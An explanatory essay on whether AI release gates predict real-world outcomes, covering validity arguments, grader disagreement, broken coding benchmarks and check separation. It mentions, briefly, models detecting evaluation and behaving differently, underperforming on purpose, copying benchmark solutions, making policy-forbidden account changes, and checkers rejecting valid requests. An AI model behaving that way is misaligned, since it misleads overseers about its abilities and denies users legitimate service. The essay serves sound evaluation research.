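# Checking whether an AI evaluation gate predicts the release outcome it is meant to predict

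## Evaluation gates and the outcomes they are meant to predict

An evaluation gate is a test, a threshold and a rule that together determine whether an organisation may release an AI model or system. Staff run the candidate (the version being considered for release) through the test, compare its score with the threshold, and follow the rule to decide what to do next. The score measures behaviour on a fixed set of inputs under test conditions, but the decision depends on what will happen once large numbers of people use the system for their own purposes. Nobody can observe that before the release, so the developer has to infer it from the score, and may infer wrongly even if the score is accurate.

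Decisions about releasing and training frontier models now depend on such inferences. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model from the public because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Two months later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen for harmful use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. The company delayed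 the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with safety progress by January.

### The parts of a gate

Anthropic defines an evaluation on its engineering pages as a test that gives an AI an input and applies grading logic to its output. A gate ties a decision to the result of that test. For example, a company might allow a new version of its chat assistant to ship if at most 2% of its replies to 1,000 selected hard prompts are unacceptable. Even this simple gate has six parts, and changing any of them makes it a different gate.

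| Part | In the chat-assistant gate | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | The new version, with the instructions and filters that users will get | A test of the bare model would describe a different system |
| Inputs | 1,000 hard prompts, with one reply to each | Another selection would give another score |
| Scoring | A grader marks each reply acceptable or unacceptable | A stricter policy or a weaker grader moves the count |
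| Threshold | 2%, or 20 replies | The number means little apart from the difficulty of the prompts |
| Rule | Pass at 20 or fewer, fail at 21 or more | It is silent on a run that crashed halfway |
| Action | Ship to all users, or hold the version back | Shipping to a few users first would carry a different risk |

A gate's decision rule includes more than its threshold, because it must also cover cases that have no score. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for systems that retrieve documents before they answer. This gate treats missing evidence as a separate result from a bad score, and requires human review of every case it does not promote. Without a rule for missing evidence, a gate may count an unmeasured item as a pass and clear a candidate with no evidence about its quality.

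### The tested question and the release outcome

The tested question is what the evaluation measures about a specific system, using specific inputs and scoring under specific conditions. For the chat assistant, it is what share of this version's replies to these 1,000 prompts this grader marks unacceptable. The release outcome is the stated event or rate that the decision is about, in a stated population of users over a stated period after release.

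An outcome must be specific enough for later observations to show whether the company achieved it. "The assistant should be safe" is too vague for that. A hypothetical company might instead aim for at most 10 unacceptable replies per 100,000, across all users' conversations, in the first 30 days after release. If the company doesn't define "unacceptable", two reviewers can read the same log and count differently. If it doesn't name the population, it can later include or exclude business customers, whichever gives the better figure. If it doesn't set a period, two bad weeks can't show that it missed the target, because the average may still recover.

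*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, defined its outcome by event, population and period. The event was a reply that a fixed automated grader assigned to one of 20 categories of misbehaviour. The population was ChatGPT traffic to GPT-5.4 Thinking from users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees, enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The period ran from day 7 to day 21 after release.

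Those exclusions are large, so Williams and colleagues describe their rates as most representative of that part of the traffic. A different fortnight could also have given a different answer. In their data on earlier models, the median category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt during deployment make this comparison less reliable.

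### Why neither number implies the other

The hypothetical company's two limits are both rates of unacceptable replies. The evaluation gate's limit of 2% is 2,000 per 100,000, which is 200 times the rate the company wants in use. The gap is reasonable because staff chose the gate's prompts for their difficulty, and most users ask for something easier most of the time.

The link between the two rates is a weighted average. Let *s* be the share of turns in real use that resemble the hard prompts, *h* the candidate's failure rate on those turns, and *o* its failure rate on all other turns. The rate in use is then

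*r = s × h + (1 − s) × o*

The gate estimates *h*, but not *s*, which depends on the users, or *o*, which depends on how the candidate handles prompts that nobody selected. The following comparison of two candidate versions assumes that 100 in every 100,000 turns resemble the hard prompts.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 1,000 hard prompts | 15 (1.5%) | 40 (4%) |
| Result at the gate | Pass | Fail |
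| Expected failures on 100 hard turns in use | 1.5 | 4 |
| Failure rate on other turns | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Expected failures on 99,900 other turns | 20 | 2 |
| Total per 100,000 turns | 21.5 | 6 |
| Against the limit of 10 | Over | Within |

Version A passes the gate but misses the target by a factor of two, while version B fails the gate but would have met the target. The two limits agree only under added assumptions. For example, if 0.5% of turns resemble the hard prompts and the candidate never fails on other turns, a 2% failure rate on the test corresponds to 10 failures per 100,000 turns in use. If that share rises to 1%, the same candidate produces 20 failures per 100,000 turns.

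Real figures show much the same pattern. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's failure rates on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" with the rates they later observed in production. The prompts come from real traffic that had previously induced misbehaviour.

| Category of disallowed content | Failures on hard prompts (%) | Observed in use (per 100,000 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0 | 63.4 |
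| Violence | 16.9 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 4.6 |

Categories with more failures on the hard prompts tend to have more incidents in use, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 across the nine categories. But the ratio of incidents to failures varies widely by category. Each percentage point of failure on the hard prompts corresponds to about 0.8 incidents per 100,000 turns for violence and about 16 for sexual content, a twentyfold difference. Non-violent wrongdoing had a perfect score on the test but 11.4 incidents per 100,000 turns, which alone would exceed the hypothetical company's limit.

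Testing on ordinary prompts instead would not work with a sample of only 1,000 turns, because failures are too rare. A candidate exactly at the limit of 10 failures per 100,000 turns would produce none in about 90% of such samples, and a candidate at three times the limit would produce none in about 74%. Hard prompts cause failures more often, so a small test can find some. Williams and colleagues consider such prompts crucial for stress-testing. They object only to using them to estimate how often misbehaviour will occur, because the prompts are a deliberately skewed sample of possible inputs.

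### What a pass can claim

The inference from a gate's score to the release outcome depends on what the gate is meant to show. Some gates are meant to show that a candidate model lacks a capability, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a server. Testers give the candidate the task, and if it fails, they conclude that users will not get it to succeed either. That conclusion has to hold even if users have better tools and more patience than the testers had, and even if the candidate underperformed on purpose.

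The assistant can produce unacceptable replies, so the chat-assistant gate tests whether they are rare. How often they occur depends as much on the mix of real prompts as on the model.

When a model has a dangerous capability, developers may rely on a gate that tests whether its safeguards hold. Anthropic's pause over its misuse classifiers is an example. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on which safeguards developers choose and how they test them. Average rates over all users are little help in judging whether safeguards hold, because the main concern is a few determined attackers who adapt to whatever blocks them.

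A more modest claim is that the new version is no worse than the old. The advantage of comparing versions is that a flaw in the test may cancel out if it affects both equally. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. Those scores can improve while the outcome in use gets worse. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in the data of Williams and colleagues, failures on the hard prompts for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. For extremism, the hard prompts gave 0.0% for four successive models, so they could not have registered a change in either direction, while the rate in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. Even when the comparison is correct, the old version may not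 have been acceptable.

One release may need several of these claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people intend) is low, and that mitigation of catastrophic harm is likely. Each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, a low rate of bad behaviour among ordinary users is poor evidence that a classifier will stop an attacker.

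### False clearance and false block

A false clearance occurs when the gate passes a candidate whose release outcome is unacceptable, as with version A. A false block occurs when the gate stops a candidate whose release outcome would have been acceptable, as with version B. Organisations can often reduce false clearances by accepting more false blocks. *AGO AI Quality Gate* reports that its "decision-grade" settings lowered the rate of unsafe promotion at every sample size in the experiment, but also increased false alarms and reduced throughput.

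No such trade is available for versions A and B. A failed on 15 hard prompts and B on 40, so any limit loose enough to admit B also admits A. Tightening the threshold to 1% would stop A but leave B blocked. The gate ranks the two versions in the wrong order, and no threshold can correct that.

A false clearance is also easier to discover than a false block, because a released version produces logs, complaints and perhaps press coverage. A blocked version like B never ships, so the company has no record of its use and nobody observes its rate of 6 per 100,000. A company that learns only from its releases will probably underestimate how often its gate stops good candidates.

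### A badly run gate and a well-run gate with the wrong question

Some errors come from how staff ran the test. The grader may mislabel replies, or someone may have left the production filters off. The prompts may have leaked into the training data, so that the candidate scored well from memory. Chance can also produce a wrong result, even when staff make no mistakes. A version whose true failure rate on such prompts is 2.5% will still pass the chat-assistant gate in about 18% of runs. In each case the company has a wrong answer to its tested question, and better execution or a larger test would correct it.

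A gate can also mislead even when it is run correctly. Business Standard, reporting on Anthropic's recommendations for safety evaluations, gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm. The model may score well on a test of refusal rates, but a person with suicidal thoughts may need an empathetic reply and guidance towards human support, so the score does not show that the model is safer. Testing ten times as many prompts would only measure the refusal rate more precisely. Likewise, if the chat-assistant company tested 100,000 hard prompts, it would know *h* to within about a tenth of a percentage point but would learn nothing more about *s* or *o*.

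A mismatch is evidence, or a reasoned finding, that the answer to the question a gate tests does not support the conclusion assumed about the release outcome. Checking whether a gate predicts its outcome means looking for mismatches. This is separate from auditing how the gate was run, because an audit can find no faults in a gate that still clears the wrong candidates.

The boundary is not always clear. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently, and one could reasonably blame this on careless test design or on the question itself. A workable way to sort such cases is to ask whether a pass would have justified the release if staff had run the test exactly as written. If not, the fault is in the link between the score and the outcome, and more careful testing of the same kind will not fix it.

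## The chain of assumptions between a test score and a release

A gate's score supports a conclusion about users only if other claims are also true, such as that the grader marks replies correctly and that users will receive the version staff tested. Designers of educational and psychological tests have developed methods over decades for stating and checking such claims, and researchers now apply those methods to AI.

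### Validity belongs to a use of the score

Kane (2013) argued in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of a score, never the test on its own. A maths exam may be a sound basis for placing pupils in a maths class but a poor one for hiring accountants, because hiring needs further assumptions, such as that exam skill carries over to bookkeeping.

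On this account, the evaluator first states the conclusion they want to draw and every assumption it depends on. They then gather evidence about those assumptions and judge how much of the conclusion the evidence supports. The chain of assumptions, with the evidence for each, is a validity argument.

Other theorists treat validity as a property of the instrument. Borsboom and colleagues, for example, require that the thing measured cause the measurement. A thermometer is valid in this sense because temperature changes the reading, however people use that reading. The hypothetical chat assistant's test would be valid if a real tendency to give unacceptable replies caused the failures on the 1,000 hard prompts. It would not be valid if the failures came from a grader that reacts to slang. But even a valid test in this sense would not be enough to decide whether to release the assistant. Version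 A really did fail less often than version B on hard prompts, yet it would still have exceeded the company's limit in use.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the two views as compatible, because one concerns what a measurement is and the other concerns how to justify a conclusion from it. They adopt the argument-based view because they want to justify conclusions. For a gate, the choice affects whether a company can rely on a test that another company validated. On Kane's account, the company adopting the test has to check the assumptions about users and filters again, because its own are different. If validity belonged to the instrument, the test would serve both companies equally well.

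### From a measurement to an inference

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as

*M(F) ∧ A → I*

Here *M(F)* is the measurement for a set of models *F*, *A* is the set of added assumptions, and *I* is the inference. *M(F)* and *A* together imply *I*, but *M(F)* alone usually doesn't. Their procedure has four steps: define the inference, state the conditions under which it holds, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The evaluator then repeats the procedure on the narrower inference.

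Freiesleben and Zezulka work through the steps on ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. That inference requires that the test photographs be independent of the models, that the results carry over to other collections of photographs, and that the categories and scoring represent the task. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. On other collections, scores also dropped sharply and rankings were stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore give up the claim about absolute error rates but keep the claim that ImageNet ranks models usefully.

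A gate with a fixed threshold, like the chat assistant's 2%, relies on an absolute score, and absolute scores on ImageNet did not hold when the photographs changed. A gate that requires the new version to do no worse than the old one relies only on their ranking, which did hold for ImageNet. But hard prompts differ from ordinary use more than one set of photographs differs from another, so a ranking on hard prompts may not hold in ordinary use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's figures for sexual content moved in opposite directions on hard prompts and in production.

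When evidence supports only a limited conclusion, an organisation should also change what it does. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case" for AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants. The institution states the claim, the evidence, the limits of its application and what will happen if the justification fails. It might permit a narrower use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. A company could write the same consequences into a gate before it sees the score, when it has less reason to argue for a convenient one.

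### Kinds of validity

Test designers distinguish several kinds of validity, each corresponding to a different way an inference can fail. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adapts five of them to claims about AI systems.

| Kind | Meaning | A question for the chat-assistant gate |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers the relevant cases | Do the prompts include every kind of request that could draw an unacceptable reply? |
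| Construct | The test captures the abstract property it is meant to measure, and only that property | Does a failure show unsafe behaviour, or trouble with long instructions? |
| Criterion | Scores agree with a separately established standard. Concurrent validity is agreement with another assessment under the same conditions; predictive validity is success in predicting later outcomes | Do expert reviewers mark the same replies the same way? Did earlier versions with more failures cause more incidents after release? |
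| External | The result holds in other settings | Does it hold for long conversations and other languages? |
| Consequential | The effects of interpreting and using the test are acceptable | Does the gate push staff to train a version that refuses harmless questions? |

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that people evaluate systems to predict how they will perform outside the evaluation, and that predictive validity should therefore come first. This argument fits a release gate well, but a company can test predictive validity directly only after it has released several versions and compared their scores with what happened after release. For a new gate, it has to rely on the other kinds of validity.

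A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately. Concluding that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a modest step, but concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a very large one. They call something that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the textbook questions, a criterion, and something that can't, such as mathematical reasoning, a construct.

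"The assistant is safe" is likewise a claim about a construct. "At most 10 unacceptable replies per 100,000 in the first 30 days" is much closer to a criterion because staff can later count the replies, so a company that states its release outcome this way has less to prove.

### The chat-assistant gate as an argument

Suppose a candidate fails on 15 of the 1,000 hard prompts and passes the gate. The company can conclude that it should release the candidate if five premises hold.

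1. **Scoring.** The grader's marks match the company's definition of an unacceptable reply.
2. **Generalisation.** The candidate would fail at about the same rate on other hard prompts of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation.** A candidate that fails on at most 2% of hard prompts will give at most 10 unacceptable replies per 100,000 in real use.
4. **Same system.** For the whole 30 days, users will receive the version, instructions and filters that staff tested.
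5. **Threshold.** Ten such replies per 100,000 do little enough harm to justify the release.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. If the company is 90% confident in each and they are independent, it should be only about 59% confident that all of them hold (0.9⁵). If they are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that researchers should concentrate on the weakest one. For example, with four independent premises at 95% and one at 50%, confidence that all five hold is 41%. Raising one of the strong premises to 99% increases this to 42%, while raising the weak one to 80% increases it to 65%.

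*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) multiplies losses in a similar way for tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. If flawed tasks reduce a test's validity by 30%, unrealistic simulated users by 20% and poor judging by 25%, at most 42% remains. Caban presents this calculation as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it is best read as a warning against judging a test by its best component.

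If a premise is false, the gate's argument no longer supports the release, but the release could still go well. For example, the argument did not support releasing version B, even though B would have met the target.

### Whether the scoring is right

A grader can give the same mark every time and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran AI agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents can change airline bookings and retail orders. The benchmark's scorer compares the final database and the agent's actions with a correct answer. Deployed services have no such answer, so Im also used a common substitute, a language model that reads the transcript and returns pass or fail.

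The model judge repeated its verdict on 98.2% of the conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scorer on only 56.2%. Im's counts imply that the benchmark's scorer passed about 53% of the conversations and the judge about 96%. A gate that required a 90% pass rate would have stopped these agents if it used the benchmark's scorer and released them if it used the judge.

To find out which scorer was wrong, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all the conversations, Im estimates that the judge passed work that the human labellers failed in 39.9% of conversations and made the opposite error in 1.8%. The benchmark's scorer was closer to the human labels but disagreed with them on task correctness in about 18% of conversations.

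In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking when it should have refused. The judge passed all 11, or 10 when it could read the full transcripts. Giving it the policy document did not help. A stronger model passed 6. When that model also had the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule without a model also caught all 11, by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. Eleven cases is a small sample, and Im was one of the two annotators. The rule also requires knowing in advance whether a change is appropriate. But the judge's errors were so skewed towards passing that a gate built on it would have produced false clearances.

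Human labels can be unreliable too. The two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.306 on whether an agent had complied with policy, even after meeting to align their criteria. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a closely related scale, for scoring that decides deployment. When careful annotators disagree this much, the company should make its definition more precise before it adjusts the grader.

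Tests that run code can look safer because a program either passes or fails them. SWE-bench gives a model a reported fault from one of 12 open-source Python projects and checks its repair with tests that the model can't see. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified in 2024. At launch, OpenAI linked the work to its Preparedness programme for dangerous capabilities, on the grounds that a flawed evaluation could understate or overstate a risk.

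The review did not catch everything. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had kept failing over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% or more of the problems, about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could have lost up to 16 percentage points on the full set of 500. OpenAI also found that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of the material in training, which raises scores. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

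Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model can score at most 70% on the sound ones, so the leading model must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, perhaps by guessing the original programmers' solutions or having seen them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

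One set of runs can also have several scores, depending on how the evaluator counts copied solutions. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks by itself, copies the answer to 20 and fails 30. It scores 70% if copying counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator drops the copied tasks. The right rule depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether the model can write repairs should not credit copying, while one that wants to know what the model will do in a real project should at least record it. If staff choose the rule after seeing the scores, they can choose whether the candidate passes.

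The direction of an error matters as much as its size. When a gate is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, tests that reject correct work make the model look less capable and lead to false clearances. In the chat-assistant gate, false clearances come from unacceptable replies that the grader passes. A candidate with 30 unacceptable replies in 1,000 should fail, but if the grader misses 40% of them, it counts only 18 and the candidate passes.

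The best answer to this objection is a set of labels from reviewers who haven't seen the grader's marks. These reviewers have to read replies that the grader passed, because checking only the replies it failed can't reveal the ones it passed by mistake. They also have to read many passed replies. In the example, 12 of the 982 are unacceptable, and a random sample of 100 would miss all 12 about 27% of the time.

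### Whether the result holds for similar prompts

Even with perfect scoring, the score on the 1,000 prompts only estimates how the model would do on all the hard prompts that staff might have chosen. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify generalizing from the tested prompts to the rest: the test data are independent of the model, each item is drawn independently from one population, and there are enough items.

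Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions when a company uses a gate repeatedly. When a version fails, staff correct the failures and test the next version on the same prompts. After several rounds, the score may measure how well staff have fixed 1,000 known cases. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes a similar problem with GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths questions. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because they had seen the originals or close copies in training.

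A less visible problem is that related prompts make the measured failure rate less precise. If all 1,000 prompts are independent, 15 failures are compatible with a true rate of about 0.9% to 2.5%, so the candidate could already exceed the 2% limit. If staff instead wrote 100 scenarios and worded each in ten ways, failures will cluster, because a candidate that mishandles one wording will often mishandle the others. With a correlation of 0.3 within scenarios, the set carries as much information as 270 independent prompts (1,000 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3), and the range widens to about 0.6% to 3.8%. Im's data have this structure, with 24 conversations for each of 90 tasks, so Im calculates uncertainty by task.

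To test the objection, the company can write new prompts using the original method, keep them from the people who train the model, and compare the failure rates on the old and new sets. A clearly higher rate on the new set would mean that the old score no longer describes hard prompts in general.

### Whether the result holds in real use

The extrapolation premise is usually the weakest of the five, because the gate doesn't measure the share of hard turns in real use or the failure rate on other turns. The candidate might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does with users.

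The company can at least calculate how much evidence it would need. If it estimates from past conversations that 0.1% of turns resemble the hard prompts, then a 2% failure rate on those turns contributes 2 unacceptable replies per 100,000. That leaves about 8 per 100,000 for all other turns. To support a rate that low with 95% confidence, staff would need to see no failures in about 37,500 ordinary prompts (3 divided by 0.00008). An automated grader that wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 would raise about 37 false alarms, which one person could check in an afternoon. The 0.1% estimate is harder to defend, because a new feature or a news event can change what people ask.

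Simulated users don't fully close the gap. Caban cites an experiment that compared simulated customers with real ones on retail tasks. The agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations also understated agents' performance on challenging tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. A company that relies on simulated conversations should therefore compare some of them with real ones. It can also compare past releases' scores with their observed rates.

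### Whether users get the tested system

The system that staff test in March may differ from the product that people use in April. Someone may add web search, shorten the system prompt to save money or replace a filter, and each change can look too small to justify another test. A record of the exact model, instructions, filters and tools in both versions would show any differences, but it would take another test to show whether they matter.

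Im ran such a test before the main experiment. The study added software around the original agent, and Im needed to know whether that software changed the agent's behaviour when its safeguards were off. On 50 airline tasks, the agent succeeded 36% of the time both with and without the added software. Seven tasks were completed only in the original arrangement and seven only in the modified one. This is evidence against a large effect, but with so few tasks the test could have missed a true difference of about 15 percentage points in either direction. The same check on a chat assistant with a 2% limit would need far more prompts.

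Im's results are a reason to retest a product even when the only change is an added safeguard. In part of the experiment, another model checked each proposed database change before it was made. The checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the conversations that Im traced, the checker rejected valid requests because the summary it received left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. An added safeguard can therefore make a product worse in ways that a test of the earlier version would not reveal.

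### Whether the threshold fits the harm

The other four premises concern what the score means and predicts, but the threshold premise concerns whether to act on it, which accurate prediction alone cannot settle. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer that correctly predicts how long applicants will stay and rejects those it expects to leave soon. The rejections may still be unjustified. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to calling both matters "validity" because supporting what a score means is different from supporting how people use it. Whatever terms it uses, a company should not present one kind of evidence as the other.

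At 20 million replies a day, a limit of 10 unacceptable replies per 100,000 still allows 60,000 of them in 30 days. Whether that is tolerable depends on what they contain, but the gate counts a crude joke and advice that leads to a serious injury as one failure each.

An average can also hide harm concentrated in one group. Freiesleben and Zezulka require a decision rule to reflect the costs and benefits of the outcomes, to be fair across subgroups and to have no negative effects on the wider system. Suppose that 2% of users write in a dialect that the assistant handles badly and receive 200 unacceptable replies per 100,000, while everyone else receives 5. The overall rate is 8.9 per 100,000, which is within the limit, but the rate for dialect users is 40 times that for everyone else. In the experiment that Caban cites, agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular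 English than with speakers of Standard American English.

To defend its threshold, the company would have to set separate limits for severe failures, report rates for the groups most likely to fare badly, and compare the expected harm from release with what would be lost by holding the candidate back. It would also have to say who made those judgements. Some harms are too rare or too severe for any observed rate to guide the choice.

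### How often test authors provide evidence

A company that builds its gate on a published benchmark may have to do much of this work itself. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. They found that 53.4% came with some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

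The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes benchmarks whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. It also doesn't measure whether benchmarks predict what happens after a release. The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it can't show how thoroughly developers check their own gates. Its coding was also imprecise, with an average agreement beyond chance of 0.524 where two reviewers read the same paper.

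Papers also often report little about whether graders agree. Caban found no chance-corrected measure of agreement in 26 of 55 papers on testing AI agents, but chose those papers to illustrate known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the field.

### The cost of checking

A developer could reply that nobody can validate all of this in the few weeks before a release. Salaudeen and colleagues largely concede this, writing that no single checklist or round of work resolves every question of validity, and that people are still improving intelligence tests after more than a century. If a release had to wait for a complete validity argument, nothing would ship, and the company might drop validation and rely on the score alone.

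The argument-based method doesn't require equal effort on every premise. A company that doubts its extrapolation premise gains little from spending another month on the grader. Reviewers can also reuse much of the evidence across releases. They can check the grader once and repeat the work only when the grader or the policy changes, and they can use records of past conversations for several releases. They do have to compare the tested and released systems every time, but that mostly requires keeping good records.

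Some checks are inexpensive. Im paid about $93 in model fees for all 2,160 conversations and the main judging, not counting Im's time or the two annotators' work, and found that one judge passed almost everything. For the chat-assistant gate, two reviewers who each spent a minute on each of the 1,000 replies would need about 33 hours in total. Paying for that time would cost little compared with training a model.

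Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist. They ask authors to publish the checklist with an explanation for each item they skip. A release team can do the same by writing "not checked" beside a premise, with the reason. The objection is strongest for a company's first release of a new kind of product, when it has no past conversations from which to estimate what users will ask. The company then can't get the missing evidence before release, but it can narrow the claim so that less evidence is needed, for instance to a few thousand users whose conversations staff will review.

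## Whether a check's result separates good releases from bad ones

A company that has already released several versions can test the extrapolation premise by comparing each version's check results with what happened once people used that version. Most gates contain several checks, and the same comparison works for a single check or for the whole gate.

The comparison needs two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases on which a check fires, meaning that it reports a problem. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases on which it fires. Separation, written *J*, is the difference between them:

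*J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate*

Suppose the chat-assistant company has records of 40 earlier versions, 20 that exceeded its limit in use and 20 that met it. A check that fired on 12 of the bad versions and 3 of the acceptable ones has a true-positive rate of 60%, a false-positive rate of 15% and a *J* of 0.45. A perfect check would have a *J* of 1. A check that fires equally often on both groups has a *J* of 0, whether it fires on every version, on none or on a random half.

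*J* doesn't depend on how common bad versions are, so the company can calculate it from a sample with equal numbers of good and bad versions. For the same reason, the company can't use *J* alone to work out how likely an alarm is to be right. *J* also gives a percentage point in the miss rate the same weight as a percentage point in the false alarm rate, though one kind of error is usually worse than the other.

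### Detecting the named fault and tracking the outcome

A check's name usually describes a fault. Whether the check detects that fault is a separate question from whether its result tracks the release outcome the gate is meant to predict.

Suppose the company has a profanity check, and reviewers confirm its result for every version. It flagged 10 of the 20 bad versions and 10 of the 20 acceptable ones, because most users who get profanity have asked for it. The check detects profanity correctly, but its *J* is 0, so it can't help decide which versions to release.

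Another check is supposed to detect invented citations. It fired on 15 of the bad versions and 4 of the acceptable ones, for a *J* of 0.55. Reviewers then found that it was reacting to long replies, which the bad versions happened to give. If staff train the next version to answer briefly, the check will stop firing whether or not that version is any better. A high *J* is weaker evidence about future versions when nobody knows why the check fires.

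### Thirteen checks in a deployed system

In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xu (2026) measured *J* for 13 automated checks in a deployed AI agent that makes interactive artifacts, called builds, from written requests. Static checks inspect a build's source code, while runtime checks load it in a browser and probe how it behaves. A separate AI judge scores the build and may trigger another attempt. The aim was to find which checks were reliable enough to become hard gates, which stop a build outright.

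Xu counted a build as broken if it failed the judge or if a user reported that it didn't work. A build counted as acceptable if it passed the judge, was published and drew no complaint. The runtime sample had 235 broken and 315 acceptable builds, and the static sample had 175 of each.

The script-error check fired on 63 of the 235 broken builds (26.8%) and 15 of the 315 acceptable ones (4.8%), so its *J* is 0.268 − 0.048 = 0.220. This was the highest *J* in the suite, but the check still missed almost three in four broken builds.

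| Check | Type | Fired on broken | Fired on acceptable | *J* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| script-error | Runtime | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 | 0.220 | 0.160 to 0.283 |
| engine-metadata | Static | 57 of 175 | 28 of 175 | 0.166 | 0.076 to 0.252 |
| version-pinning | Static | 29 of 175 | 15 of 175 | 0.080 | 0.010 to 0.150 |
| manifest-DOM | Static | 0 of 175 | 5 of 175 | −0.029 | −0.065 to −0.002 |
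| control-reachability | Runtime | 12 of 235 | 9 of 315 | 0.022 | −0.010 to 0.061 |
| manifest-presence | Static | 171 of 175 | 168 of 175 | 0.017 | −0.023 to 0.060 |
| error-hook-order | Static | 170 of 175 | 168 of 175 | 0.011 | −0.030 to 0.055 |
| editable-schema | Static | 174 of 175 | 175 of 175 | −0.006 | −0.032 to 0.016 |
| import-order | Static | 18 of 175 | 21 of 175 | −0.017 | −0.085 to 0.050 |
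| interaction-smoke | Runtime | 50 of 235 | 73 of 315 | −0.019 | −0.088 to 0.052 |
| document-language | Static | 0 of 175 | 0 of 175 | 0.000 | −0.021 to 0.021 |
| blank-frame A | Runtime | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0.000 | −0.012 to 0.016 |
| blank-frame B | Runtime | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0.000 | −0.012 to 0.016 |

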